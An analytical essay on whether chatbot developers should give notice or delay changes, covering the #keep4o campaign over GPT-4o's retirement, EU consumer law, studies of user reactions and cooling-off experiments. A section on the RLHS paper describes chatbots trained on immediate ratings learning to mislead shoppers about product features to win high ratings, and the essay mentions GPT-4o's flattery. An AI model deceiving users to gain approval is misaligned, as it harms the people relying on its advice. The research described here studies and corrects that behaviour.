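No court or regulator appears to have applied Article 19 to a chatbot. #keep4o, a campaign by supporters of GPT-4o, based its *EU / EEA Consumer Complaint Guide* (2026) on the directive. The campaign issued the guide in March in German, English and French, with a template email in each language.

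Pandit and colleagues rely instead on the EU's 1993 directive on unfair contract terms. They examined the terms of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, DeepSeek and Le Chat as they stood on November 6, 2025, with two people reading each set. All six companies promised 30 days' notice of changes to the terms but reserved the right to change the service without notice. The directive's list of potentially unfair terms includes those that let a supplier alter a service without a valid reason. Companies usually cite improvement or security as the reason. Pandit and colleagues argue that such a reason should count only if the company tells consumers about the change and the change either is meant to benefit them or does benefit them. They also suggest that a large enough change to the service may amount to a change in the terms. No authority has yet ruled on these arguments.

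### How much notice developers give

Some companies promise more than Pandit and colleagues' summary suggests. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* allow it to change the service for many reasons, including ordinary development, but require at least 30 days' notice of any change that materially harms the user. A user who objects must stop using the service. OpenAI gave 15 days' notice before retiring GPT-4o in 2026, which was half of what these terms require for Europeans if the retirement counted as materially harmful. The company could reply that the newer models were better for nearly everyone.

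In a press release issued three days before the retirement, #keep4o (2026) also accused OpenAI of breaking Altman's earlier promise of "plenty of notice". *On the impact of removal, the failure of replacements*, a campaign website, adds that OpenAI posted the announcement on its own site late in the evening and did not contact users directly.

The promises vary by customer:

| | Warning | What the customer can do |
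|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, August 2025 | None | Protest, or switch |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, February 2026 | 15 days | Move to another model |
| OpenAI's European consumer terms | At least 30 days, if the change materially harms the user | Stop using the service |
| OpenAI's agreement with business customers, June 2025 | An email if an update materially reduces what the service can do | Decide within five business days to end the contract, on 30 days' notice |
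| Article 19 of the EU directive | "Reasonably in advance", if the harm is more than minor | End the contract free of charge within 30 days |

Anthropic keeps more freedom in its agreement with British consumers. Its *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) let it change a subscription's features from time to time and do not guarantee that any of them will remain available. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026) found that the companion apps Nomi, HiWaifu, Paradot and Linky, which offer a chatbot as a friend or romantic partner, reserved the right to change their terms immediately and without notice.

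New subscribers do get an ordinary cooling-off period. OpenAI gives Europeans 14 days to cancel a subscription and get a refund for the unused part. Anthropic also gives British subscribers 14 days, but anyone who uses Claude during that time loses the refund. Both periods start with the subscription, so they don't help a customer whose chatbot changes two years later.

### What GPT-4o's defenders asked for

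Two studies of the #keep4o campaign give some idea of whether notice and exit would have satisfied the people who objected most. Lai collected 1,482 English-language X posts that used the hashtag between August 6 and 14, 2025. Two researchers checked every post against ten codes, with high agreement. About 27 percent of posts described an attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, 13 percent described dependence on it for work or other tasks, and 6 percent described both. Most posts, 59 percent, matched none of the codes.

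Lai then tested whether people who wrote about losing their choice of model were more likely to protest in terms of rights, using a program that searched the posts for listed words and phrases. Rights language appeared in 27.7 percent of posts that mentioned a loss of choice in any form and 14.9 percent of the others. Language of grief and friendship showed no such clear difference. Among posts with the most coercive wording, such as "forced" or "imposed", 51.6 percent used rights language, but there were only 31 of these posts. The association is partly to be expected, because talk of consent and choice counted as rights language. It still suggests that people objected to how OpenAI removed the model, separately from missing it.

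Wu covered a longer period and many more people, with 61,846 original posts from 6,270 accounts in 38 languages between August 2025 and March 2026. A language model, GPT-4o mini, sorted the posts into categories written by Wu. After Wu removed posts that made no sense on their own, 57,419 remained, and 48 percent of those made at least one specific demand. The percentages below are shares of the posts that made a demand, and they add up to more than 100 because one post could make up to three demands.

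| Demand | Share of posts |
|---|---|
| OpenAI should explain model changes and take responsibility for them | 46.3% |
| Keep or restore access to GPT-4o | 42.1% |
| Stop altering the model's behavior through safety measures, switching between models and similar steps | 20.9% |
| Give users more control over which model they use | 19.8% |
| Stop portraying the model's users as addicted or deluded | 12.9% |
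| Respect the rights and welfare of users or of AI | 12.2% |
| Give fair notice, time to move and an adequate replacement | 11.6% |
| Preserve the model for the long term, for instance by letting people run it themselves | 3.5% |
| Compensate users or offer other redress | 1.1% |

Far more posts asked for the model itself than for a better transition, which makes sense if people saw GPT-4o as irreplaceable. One user in Lai's sample had named the chatbot Rui and wrote that without GPT-4o, "he's not Rui". A right to cancel the subscription would have done little for this person, because no other company could supply GPT-4o. Lai found few posts about moving to another service, and alternatives were the main subject of only 2.3 percent of the posts Wu analyzed. Of the protections in Article 19, continued access to the old version comes closest to what these users wanted, but the company decides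 whether to offer it.

The most common demand was for explanation and responsibility, which neither a waiting period nor a choice of old models would meet. A developer could meet part of it by publishing what it changed and why, without delaying the change.

These percentages are rough. Wu has so far checked the sorting only for people's reasons, not their demands, using one human reader and a sample of 200 posts. Both studies also drew on people who chose to post under a hashtag calling for GPT-4o's survival. The accounts in Wu's sample averaged ten posts each, and Lai's 1,482 posts came from 381 accounts. A committed group can be very visible. A week before the retirement, the host of a live podcast with Altman remarked that thousands of messages about GPT-4o were arriving in the chat (Fortune, 2026). Neither study can show how many ChatGPT users wanted the model back, or whether its defenders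 would have accepted a waiting period.

### The costs of keeping old versions

Every model a developer keeps available needs computing power, testing and repairs, and some of that cost stays the same however few people use it. Suppose an old model has fixed costs of $1 million a month. With 100,000 users, that is $10 each, or half of a $20 monthly subscription. If 90,000 of them stop using it, the cost rises to $100 for each remaining user. A promise to keep every version indefinitely would therefore soon become expensive. OpenAI cited low use to justify retiring GPT-4o.

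It may also be unclear which version to keep, because OpenAI changed GPT-4o repeatedly under the same name. According to Wu, on February 17, 2026, four days after the retirement, the company removed the API version that tracked ChatGPT's GPT-4o. The newest fixed copy still listed in August 2026 dated from November 2024. Someone who switched to that copy would have been using a different version of GPT-4o from the one many people were defending in 2025.

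Offering a choice of versions is most difficult when the old version may be dangerous. ContentGrip's *OpenAI retires GPT-4o amid backlash over AI emotional dependency* describes lawsuits alleging that GPT-4o encouraged self-harm in vulnerable users. OpenAI had also said that GPT-5 improved on the older model partly by reducing unhealthy emotional reliance. Yet some of the people who asked for GPT-4o were vulnerable too. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Retires GPT-4o as It Consolidates ChatGPT Models* quotes users who called it a vital accessibility aid, including one with a chronic illness who used it to manage energy and prepare for medical appointments. The lawsuits are allegations and the testimonials come from campaigners, so they don't establish whether the model did more harm than good.

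OpenAI tried a compromise while GPT-4o was still available. In September 2025 Nick Turley, its head of ChatGPT, confirmed that ChatGPT could switch models in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had chosen. This kept GPT-4o available while removing it from the conversations where it might do the most damage. Those were also the conversations that mattered most to people who valued GPT-4o for emotional support. About a fifth of the posts making demands in Wu's sample objected to interventions of this kind.

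A choice of versions also does least for the people a cooling-off period is meant to help, because it protects people who already know that they dislike a change. If OpenAI had offered both versions of GPT-4o in April 2025, users who found the flattery ridiculous would have switched to the earlier one, while users who enjoyed it would have stayed, including those who would later regret acting on its praise. Many others would have kept whichever version was the default, as most Claude Code users did when Anthropic made its effort setting easier to find.

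One person's choice of version also doesn't protect anyone else. If an old image model produces abusive pictures, offering a safer model alongside it doesn't help the people in the pictures. Developers would therefore need the power to withdraw a dangerous version without notice, which a company could abuse by calling a version dangerous when it was merely expensive. Publishing the test results behind each emergency withdrawal would make such abuse harder and give users some of the explanation they most often demanded.

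## Whether users' reactions to AI changes fade

The case for a waiting rule assumes that users' reactions change during the wait. Suppose a developer makes its chatbot curter, users complain, and a month later most of the complaints have stopped. The first reaction may have been a passing mood, and users may have got used to the new manner. But the developer may also have fixed the chatbot, or the unhappy users may have quit using it or stopped posting about it.

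A drop in complaints supports a waiting rule only if users got used to the change. If complaints fell because the developer fixed the problem, the developer was right to act on them. If they fell because unhappy users left, waiting merely removed those users from the count. For example, if 40 of 100 users dislike a change and half of those 40 quit, the share who dislike it falls from 40 percent to 25 percent (20 of the remaining 80), although nobody has changed their mind.

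### Change aversion at Google

*Measuring the User Experience on a Large Scale* (Rodden, Hutchinson and Fu, 2010) describes a redesign of iGoogle, a homepage that users could personalize. In Google's weekly surveys, visitors' satisfaction on a seven-point scale fell after the redesign and later recovered. The team attributed the drop to change aversion, concluded that people liked the new page once they were used to it, and kept it. If the team was right, reversing the redesign after the first bad survey would have removed a page that users came to like.

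However, the survey could only reach people who still visited the page. Rodden and colleagues noted the same weakness in counts of active users, which could rise even if every user from the week before had left. They recommended also measuring retention, the share of one period's users who are still there later. They gave no retention figure for the iGoogle redesign, so users leaving could explain some of the recovery.

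Sedley's *Change aversion* defines the term as a negative short-term reaction to a product change. Sedley, who studied it at Google, expected satisfaction to return to its old level or rise above it if the change was an improvement. If the change made the product worse, he expected satisfaction to settle at a lower level, as he thought had happened when Netflix split its streaming and DVD services. Users can react the same way to both kinds of change on launch day.

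Spool (2012), in *Google’s Take on “Change Aversion” Misses the Point*, objected that people are not averse to change, citing a teenager delighted with her first cell phone. Sedley and Müller (2013), in *Minimizing Change Aversion for the Google Drive Launch*, excluded such cases from the definition of change aversion because someone getting a first phone loses nothing familiar. ChatGPT users clearly lost something familiar when OpenAI removed GPT-4o in August 2025.

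Sedley and Müller also thought companies could prevent much of the reaction. When Google replaced its list of online documents with Google Drive, it warned users, explained the benefits and let people switch between the old and new versions. Surveys of random samples of users then found no aversion. But Google compared this launch with earlier ones, not with a control group, and Sedley and Müller wanted research on whether the people who answered such surveys were typical. If they were right about the cause, some of the anger after a sudden change comes from how the company introduced it, and the company could prevent that anger instead of waiting for it to pass.

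### Reddit posts before and after new models

The broadest evidence on chatbots comes from Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026), in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*. They collected 668,063 posts from 20 Reddit forums, written between October 2022 and December 2025. A language model classified posts as positive, neutral or negative toward the chatbot they mentioned. In a check against human readers, it found 40 of 42 negative posts but wrongly called 11 others negative. The researchers then compared equal periods before and after each of 35 releases, using a different length for each company. Five of the releases show how much the response varied:

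| Release | Days in each period | Change in positive posts | Change in negative posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 46 | −3.5 points | +10.3 points |
| GPT-5.1 | 46 | +3.1 points | −4.3 points |
| Claude 4 | 55 | +5.3 points | −10.5 points |
| Claude 4.1 | 55 | −0.5 points | +6.4 points |
| Gemini 2.5 | 104 | +3.7 points | +0.1 points |

People on Reddit welcomed Claude 4 about as strongly as they rejected GPT-5, which supports Spool's point. Negative posts about OpenAI's models had been rising by about 0.12 points a week since late 2022, but that trend would account for less than one of the 10.3 points in the reaction to GPT-5.

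An average over 46 days cannot show whether the anger faded. If people posted at a steady rate, a rise of 30 points for the first nine days and 5.5 points for the other 37 would average almost the same as a rise that stayed at 10.3 points throughout. A waiting rule would make sense in the first case but do little in the second.

#### The nine-day check

Rahimzadeh and colleagues tested whether the length of the period affected the themes they found, such as frustration at a removed feature or a belief that performance had declined. They recalculated the change in each theme using periods one-fifth as long, or about nine days on each side for OpenAI. For GPT-5, the results correlated at 0.78 with those from the full periods, so people complained about roughly the same things in the first nine days as over the whole 46.

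Users may still have complained less as time went on. The first nine days are part of the 46, so the two sets of results share many posts and would be similar to some extent whatever happened later. A correlation also doesn't measure size, so if every theme had shrunk by half after the ninth day, the pattern would have stayed the same. Attitudes can also change within a theme, since someone can write about losing GPT-4o furiously in August and with resignation in September. Rahimzadeh and colleagues did not repeat the check for positive and negative posts. Comparing days 1 to 9 with days 10 to 46 would have been a better test of fading.

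The match was also weaker for some other releases, at 0.55 for GPT-5.1 and 0.30 for Claude 4. Small samples explain part of this. There were only 236 posts in the nearly two weeks before Claude 4, compared with 1,502 in the nine days before GPT-5.

#### The partial recovery at GPT-5.1

When OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the share of negative posts fell by 4.3 points, or about two-fifths of the earlier rise. An obvious explanation is that OpenAI had fixed some of what users disliked, since their complaints had helped to shape the new model. OpenAI had also brought back GPT-4o within five days of launching GPT-5, so even the nine-day period includes a fix of this kind.

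Frustration at removed features, one of the themes, apparently grew after the first weeks of GPT-5, which suggests that people had not simply calmed down by November. The theme appeared in almost no posts before GPT-5 and in about 7 percent in the first weeks after it. With GPT-5.1, the theme's share fell by 9.2 percentage points, so it must have been at least 9.2 percent during the 46 days before that release, which began in late September. The comparison is rough because the software checked each post only against themes found in the same batch, and may have missed some themes in some batches.

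New events could have kept the anger going. In late September, OpenAI confirmed that it was switching models in emotional conversations. In early November, according to Wu, an OpenAI employee wrote of GPT-4o, "I hope it dies soon". A user who was still angry in November may have been reacting to these events rather than to the August launch.

#### Enthusiasm that fades, and complaints that change their name

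Favorable reactions can be short-lived too. Rahimzadeh and colleagues cite Gemini 2.5, which Google released in March 2025, as a case where a shift in sentiment seems to have lasted only several weeks. The early praise may have been a reaction to novelty, which would support waiting. But Google replaced the model on May 6 with a newer version that some users called worse, so their tastes may have stayed the same while the product changed.

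A complaint can also seem to fade when people only describe it differently. Shortly before releasing Claude 4.1, Anthropic announced weekly limits on use, which took effect after the release. Posts about pricing and limits fell from 12.2 to 6.1 percent, while posts about inconsistent behavior and disappointed expectations increased. Rahimzadeh and colleagues concluded that much of this was the same grievance, from users who had first dreaded the limits and then had their work interrupted by them. A developer that counted only complaints about pricing and limits would have thought that its customers were accepting the change.

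### Replika's users in February 2023

It is easier to see whether people adapt to an unpopular change when the developer leaves it in place for weeks, as happened with Replika, a companion app. On February 3, 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the app's developer to stop processing Italians' data, citing the risk to minors. The developer then removed erotic role-play for users everywhere. Chatbots that had returned a user's advances now answered "let's change the subject". On March 24, seven weeks after the order, the developer let people who had joined before February go back to the earlier version.

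*Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a study in *Nature Human Behaviour* that compares this change with the launch of GPT-5. De Freitas, a Harvard Business School professor, and his colleagues analyzed 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after each event. The share of negative posts rose from 13 to 38 percent on the Replika forums and from 20 to 33 percent on the ChatGPT forums. Many people wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". These averages, like the Reddit study of releases, do not show whether the reaction weakened within the 30 days.

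An earlier paper by the same team, *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024), tracked the Replika reaction day by day in 12,793 posts from January and February 2023. After the change, the share of negative posts was clearly above its earlier average of 24.6 percent every day until the end of February, except on February 25, when it was 26.4 percent, too close to the average to count as a difference. If the company had waited 14 days, the anger would not have disappeared.

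The reaction may still have shrunk, because a share that drops from 60 to 35 percent is still above 25. The size of the reaction is also uncertain. Before the change, the share averaged about 25 percent in the earlier paper and was 13 percent in the later study. Afterwards, it was about 38 percent in both. The rise was therefore about 13 or 25 points, depending on how the team selected and classified the posts.

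The change itself very probably caused the rise. De Freitas and colleagues found no similar rise at the same time in 2022, or after another Replika update in June 2023. They also read 100 of the posts that their software had labeled sad, and in 60 of these posts, users linked their sadness to changes in the chatbot. Posts mentioning refunds rose from 3 before the change to 321 after it.

But the team did not follow individual users, and the mix of people posting changed as the forums grew from 93 posts a day to 374. Angry people who had never posted before could have kept the negative share high even while earlier posters calmed down. Anyone who quit Replika and its forums would have lowered that share. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, a review of research on altered and lost AI companions, finds that the evidence links such disruptions to distress but does not establish that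 they cause it.

De Freitas and colleagues tried to establish cause with an experiment on 320 people who used companion apps. They asked some to imagine that an update had made their companion cold. On a 100-point scale, these people expected to mourn the old companion at 51 if they could not get it back, and 39 if they could. People who imagined no change scored 8, or 16 if the company offered a way back anyway. Quickly restoring the old companion might therefore leave much of the hurt in place. But people may be poor at predicting their feelings, and the participants were asked only once.

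Some people stay attached to a lost model for much longer than a month. Fortune found users still building substitutes for GPT-4o six months after OpenAI first removed it, but nobody knows how many others who objected in August had stopped caring by then.

After GPT-5, negative posts rose by 13 points over 30 days in one Reddit study and by 10.3 points over 46 days in the other. The gap could come from the studies' different posts or different software rather than from fading. A third analysis, *Mutual Wanting in Human--AI Interaction* (2025), found that the average tone of comments fell from 0.479 to 0.435, which is still favorable. When studies differ this much on the size of the first reaction, researchers cannot use small differences between them to tell how it changed.

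### The same people over four weeks

To rule out repair and departure as explanations, researchers have to keep the chatbot fixed and question the same people repeatedly. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) did both in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They adjusted the internal activity of an open model, Llama 3.1, in measured steps, instead of giving it written instructions. This produced five versions that differed in how much they acted as if they wanted a relationship with the user. The warmest joked, expressed feelings and claimed to have had experiences of its own, while the coldest was formal and distant.

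The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one version each. The participants talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, about either personal matters or British politics. After each conversation they rated it from 0 to 100 for how engaging, likeable and helpful it was.

In the first session, participants found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cool ones, but by the twentieth the gap was only 4 points. Ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points a session, and ratings of the cool versions rose by 0.19. Slightly more than half of the change therefore came from participants finding the cool versions more engaging over time.

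Of the three explanations, only adaptation fits well. Each participant talked to the same version of the chatbot throughout, so repairs played no part. Departures are an unlikely explanation, because 89 percent of participants finished the study and the analysis allowed for each person's own starting level and trend. Boredom with the daily questions cannot explain the result either, because it should have lowered the ratings of the cool versions too.

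The experiment supports the first premise of the argument for delay, at least for people's enjoyment of a friendly manner. A developer that relied on first-day ratings would have overestimated the warm versions' lead in engagement almost threefold. It would still have chosen the versions that participants rated higher at the end. The overestimate would matter more in training, where a lead of 11 points might outweigh a loss of accuracy that a lead of 4 points would not.

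The gap also narrowed gradually, by 0.36 points a session. At that rate, three more sessions would narrow it by about one point, and ten sessions, or two working weeks, by about 3.6 points. The American three-day period would therefore cover very little of this change, and the European fourteen-day period would cover about half of the change seen over four weeks. In both cases, people would have to use the new version during the period for the gap to narrow.

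Participants rated the warm and cool versions about equally helpful throughout the month. So a developer who wants to learn which manner helps people more might do better to ask users about helpfulness on the first day than to wait four weeks and ask which chatbot they like.

#### Liking less, missing more

Attachment, by contrast, grew over time. Once a week, Kirk and colleagues asked participants how sad they felt when the conversations ended. Their ratings rose by nearly 2 points a week on average, and faster with warmer versions of the chatbot. Most of the increase came in the last week, when people were about to lose access. At the end, 44 percent chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot. The odds of doing so were twice as high as in a separate group who had talked to it only once, though the researchers had not randomly assigned people to the two groups.

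Twenty-three percent of participants came to like the chatbot less while becoming sadder to part from it. Waiting can therefore weaken one reaction and strengthen another. A developer that surveyed users of a friendly chatbot after a month, rather than on the first day, might find that they enjoyed it less but would miss it more.

This may help explain why the anger over Replika and GPT-4o lasted so long. After months of use, people may no longer find a chatbot exciting but still be upset to lose it. Kirk and colleagues did not test this. Their participants started with an unfamiliar chatbot that never changed, so the study measured how people get used to a chatbot's manner, not how they recover when a company takes away one they already know.

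### Following users through a real change

The four main sources of evidence differ in which explanations they leave open:

| Evidence | What happened over time | Could repair explain it? | Could departure explain it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's iGoogle surveys | Satisfaction fell, then recovered | Possibly | Yes |
| Reddit posts from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 | Negative posts rose, then partly fell | Yes | Yes |
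| Reddit posts about Replika | Negative posts stayed above their earlier level | No, the restoration came later | No, but it could hide even more anger |
| Kirk and colleagues' experiment | The lead of the warm versions shrank | No | Very little of it |

Only the last of these can separate adaptation from the alternatives, and it does not involve a change to a familiar product. Researchers could get closer to doing so for a familiar product by following individual Reddit accounts. A study described in Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* followed nearly 2,000 Replika users this way, comparing their posts from the year before they first mentioned the app with those from the year after. It measured signs of loneliness and depression, not opinions of an update, but the same method could show whether the people who condemned GPT-5 in August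 2025 still did so in October, although it would miss anyone who had stopped posting.

A developer could run a much better test by choosing existing users at random, moving half of them to a new version, leaving the rest on the old one, and changing neither version for a month. It would survey both groups on the first day, after two weeks and after four weeks, and ask anyone who quit why they left. If users adapted, the opinions of individual users on the new version would improve relative to those of users on the old one. If unhappy users left, more people would quit the new version than the old one.

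OpenAI already divides its users this way for A/B tests, so the main additions would be the repeated questions and the month without changes. The company would have to end that month early if the new version turned out to be dangerous.

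## Whether the later judgement is the better one

A waiting rule would have the developer act on a user's second opinion of a chatbot when it differs from the first. The job applicant's second opinion was better because it drew on new facts, and without them it might have been calmer but no better.

### Ratings before and after the outcome

People who rate advice as soon as they read it are partly making a forecast. A shopper who gives a chatbot top marks for recommending a television expects to be happy with it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that training on such forecasts corrupts the advice. The training rewards a chatbot for a higher rating whether it recommended a better television or made the shopper expect more from the same one.

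Their argument compares two averages, which in simplified form are:

- Foresight rating = Σ b(s | m) × U(s)
- Hindsight rating = Σ P(s) × U(s)

Here s is a possible state of the world, such as the television having the 8K resolution the shopper needs, and U(s) is how well her decision turns out in that state. In the first average, b(s | m) is the probability she gives to that state after reading the chatbot's message m. In the second, P(s) is the probability according to a model of the world that has not been given the message. The chatbot can raise the first average by changing her beliefs, but it can raise the second only by leading her to a better decision.

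Suppose a television has a 20 percent chance of being 8K, and buying it is worth 1 point to the customer if it is and −1 if it isn't. The chatbot assures her that it is, and she now puts the chance at 90 percent. Her foresight rating is 0.9 − 0.1, or 0.8, but her hindsight rating averages 0.2 − 0.8, or −0.6. If the chatbot had been candid, she would have bought nothing and both ratings would be 0. Training therefore favors the bluff if it uses foresight ratings and candor if it uses hindsight ratings.

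Letting users live with the advice before rating it would be slow, and some would suffer from bad advice in the meantime. Liang and colleagues simulated the outcomes instead. A large language model played a customer who talked to the chatbot and chose a product, then rated the service only after learning whether the product had the required feature. The simulator can be wrong about the world, but the chatbot's claims don't affect the simulated outcome, so misleading the customer would not improve its rating. Training worked nearly as well when the researchers replaced the simulator with the chatbot's own model, which was a tenth of the size.

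The researchers scored each simulated customer's decision at 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product without the required feature. Buying a suitable product scored up to 1, with higher scores for prices closer to that of the cheapest suitable one. After training on immediate ratings, one chatbot was rated 0.97 by the customers on a scale from −1 to 1, but their decisions scored an average of −0.71. After training on hindsight ratings, it was rated 0.41 and their decisions scored an average of 0.18. The researchers found the same pattern for restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses.

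#### Two hundred shoppers

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people online and gave each of them one of ten shopping tasks, which specified a feature the product had to have. The researchers randomly assigned half of them to a chatbot trained on immediate ratings and half to one trained on hindsight ratings. Participants could ask about the feature and the price, then decided whether to buy and rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether their product had the feature. Everyone rated the chatbot again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

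| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the decision | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating in hindsight | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average score of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A developer that looked only at the first row would have thought the two chatbots equally good. Studying the immediate ratings more closely would not have helped much, because the first chatbot's ratings did not correlate significantly with how well people's decisions turned out.

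The typical participant finished the study in just under five minutes, so cooling off does not explain the drop in ratings from 3.74 to 2.65. People changed their ratings because they had learned what they had bought. There is no obvious reason why their ratings would have fallen if they had waited two weeks without finding out. The study did not test this, since it had no buyers who rated the chatbot a second time without learning the outcome. The shopping was also artificial, because the researchers told participants what to want, whereas a person asking a chatbot about a career or a marriage may not know what they want.

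Liang and colleagues also calculated how much hindsight is enough. Suppose that each period's consequences count γ times as much as those of the period before, and that the value of a single period can vary by at most R. A comparison of two chatbots that takes in N periods of consequences can then be wrong by at most:

γ^(N+1) × R / (1 − γ)

If γ is 0.9 and R is 1, the maximum error is 9 points with no hindsight, 3.1 after ten periods and 0.4 after thirty. Waiting reduces the maximum error only because consequences appear in the meantime. A shopper finds out within a day whether her television is 8K, but someone who followed a chatbot's advice to change careers may need years to find out how it turned out. A fixed wait of 14 days would be needlessly long for the shopper and far too short for the career changer.

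Someone can know everything that happened and still not know what would have happened otherwise. In one failure the researchers report, a simulated customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two machines had them, one at $950 and one at $770. The hindsight-trained chatbot said only the $950 machine did, and the customer bought it. This customer would be satisfied in hindsight too, because the racks do adjust and nobody has mentioned the cheaper machine. Likewise, the job applicant knows that the flattering advice led to no interview, but not whether blunter advice would have led to one.

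Luck is another problem with judging advice by real outcomes. If a chatbot correctly tells ten people that a plan has a 90 percent chance of working, one of them will probably be disappointed and may give the chatbot a low rating. A developer can average out much of this luck over thousands of ratings, but not when responding to one vivid complaint.

### Time to think, with nothing new to learn

Cooling-off laws for doorstep sales rely on a different idea, that time to think can improve a decision even if the buyer learns nothing new. Imas, Kuhn and Mironova (2016) tested this in *Waiting to Choose* with 122 online workers, who earned $20 for about three hours. The workers counted the zeros in tables of digits, which took about a minute per table, and could split the tables between two one-hour periods. On one set of terms, they could do 40 tables all in the first period, 60 all in the second,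 or a mixture of the two. Putting the work off meant more counting for the same pay in a session of the same length.

Workers who chose as soon as they saw the terms scheduled an average of 30.4 tables for the first period. Those who had an hour to do as they liked between seeing the terms and choosing scheduled about five more, an increase of 17 percent. The share of choices that put all the work first was 46 percent without the wait and 73 percent with it. The effect was smaller and not statistically significant when postponing the work did not increase it, so that neither choice was clearly better.

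Another group waited an hour without seeing the terms, then chose as soon as they saw them. Their choices did not differ significantly from those of people who had not waited. The hour helped only people who knew what they would have to decide. A further group chose immediately, but for work that would start an hour later. They assigned only about one more table to the first period, so the delay before the work explained little of the effect.

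Imas and colleagues repeated the main comparison with 72 people in a laboratory, where they could not use phones or talk to one another. The wait again increased early work, by 14 percent. It did not make people more thoughtful in general. On three trick questions that they had not seen before the wait, those who had waited averaged 2.00 correct answers, compared with 1.97 for those who had not.

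The team also ran a field experiment at a grocery store in Bukavu, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. They gave 258 customers a coupon for one bag of flour, which gained another bag for each day the customer held on to it, up to five. When customers could redeem the coupon on the day they received it, 25 percent took the single bag. When they had to wait until the next day for the first bag, only 9 percent took it at the first opportunity. This result is harder to interpret than the others because customers who could redeem at once were already in the store, while everyone else had to come back anyway and so had less reason to settle for one bag.

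These experiments are the best evidence that time alone can improve a choice. They also show what a developer would have to do to get that benefit. If a developer delayed a change for two weeks without telling anyone, its users would be like the workers who waited without seeing the terms. It could instead show users sample answers from the old and new versions, tell them it would ask for their choice in a week, and then ask. But the workers were choosing between more and less of a dull task, where almost everyone would agree on the better answer, while people who prefer different manners in a chatbot have no such common standard.

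#### Calmer responses to unfair offers

The better decision is harder to identify when the first one expresses anger. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. People often turn down small offers, giving up money to punish unfairness.

Grimm and Mengel (2010), in *Let me sleep on it*, had 168 students play an ultimatum game over 10 euros. Half of the responders decided at once, and the other half first filled in a questionnaire for about ten minutes. The acceptance rate for offers of 1 euro was zero without the delay and 66 percent with it. For offers of 2 euros, it was 16 percent without the delay and 75 percent with it. The delay made no significant difference to higher offers. These percentages rest on few people, because only 42 pairs played in each condition and many of the offers were fair.

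A longer pause had much less effect in another experiment. Oechssler, Roider and Schmitz (2008), in *Cooling-Off in Negotiations*, ran the game online with 1,250 participants. Proposers could offer either an equal split or 2 euros out of 10. Responders decided immediately, then learned that they could change their decision 24 hours later, and 93 percent came back to change or confirm it. When they were playing for cash, the number who rejected the unfair offer fell only from 40 to 37 out of 94. When they were playing for tickets in a lottery with 500-euro prizes, rejections fell from 31 to 23 out of 112, which was statistically significant.

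Oechssler and colleagues concluded that cooling off works when people see the stakes as high. The two experiments' results may also differ because of when people first had to answer. Grimm and Mengel delayed the first decision, while Oechssler and colleagues asked for one and then allowed a revision. A person who has already rejected an offer may want to be consistent, like the buyers who talk themselves into a purchase they have made. If so, a developer would learn more by delaying its question than by collecting a rating and later inviting users to revise it. Nobody has compared the two methods directly, and the experiments differed in other ways too.

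Accepting 2 euros is the better decision for someone who only wants money. For someone who thinks unfair people should be punished, the first decision may have been right, and ten minutes of questions about favorite colors gave them no reason to change it. Grimm and Mengel ask why people decide differently at first, when nobody is rushing them, if the delayed decision shows their true preferences.

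The delay also made a low offer more profitable for the proposer than an equal one. At the acceptance rates that Grimm and Mengel observed, offering 1 euro with the delay earned the proposer 9 euros about two-thirds of the time, or roughly 6 euros on average, while an equal split could never earn more than 5. Without the delay, offering 1 euro earned nothing. If a company knew that it would hear from its customers only after they had calmed down, it too might profit from unpopular changes. In the car-dealer model, by contrast, the wait makes the seller behave better, because the emotion that fades is enthusiasm for the seller's product.

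#### Rule-makers and delayed decisions

A person who decides after a wait might expect others to respect the decision more. Grossmann (2026), in *Paternalism and Deliberation*, tested this with 2,702 American adults. Each made rules for another person who would play a game with 25 boxes, and could cap how many the player opened. The player would earn $20 for every box opened but lose everything if an opened box contained a "curveball". Some rule-makers learned that the player would decide at once, others that the player would have a day to think, and others that the player could revise a first decision the next day.

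The average cap was 17.4 boxes for players who decided at once, 17.7 for those who had to wait a day and 17.3 for those who could revise. Grossmann had enough participants to detect a difference of about one box, and the statistical evidence strongly favored no effect. Another group could also impose the one-day wait themselves. Thirty-nine percent did so, and their caps were no looser than those of people who did not. The share who restricted the player in some way rose from 68 to 78 percent. If regulators behave in the same way, a waiting rule for AI would add to other restrictions rather than replace them.

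The rule-makers believed that a wait would help. On average, they thought a player should open 9.6 boxes, and they expected the typical player to open 12.2 at once but 11.1 after a day. That change is an improvement by their own standard, but it is slightly for the worse if the aim is the highest average winnings, which would mean opening 12 or 13 boxes. Only four people played the game, so the experiment shows what rule-makers expect from a wait, not what a wait does. It also shows how easily someone can call a later decision better because it is closer to what they would have chosen.

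### When the first reaction is the better one

A person can stop objecting to something that is still bad for her. Suppose an update makes a chatbot open every answer with a disclaimer that takes ten seconds to scroll past. In the first week a user complains. By the sixth week she scrolls without noticing and rates the chatbot as highly as before, although she still loses ten seconds per answer. Her complaint was accurate, and the later rating shows only that she has stopped objecting. A developer that waited six weeks to collect ratings would wrongly conclude that the disclaimer was harmless.

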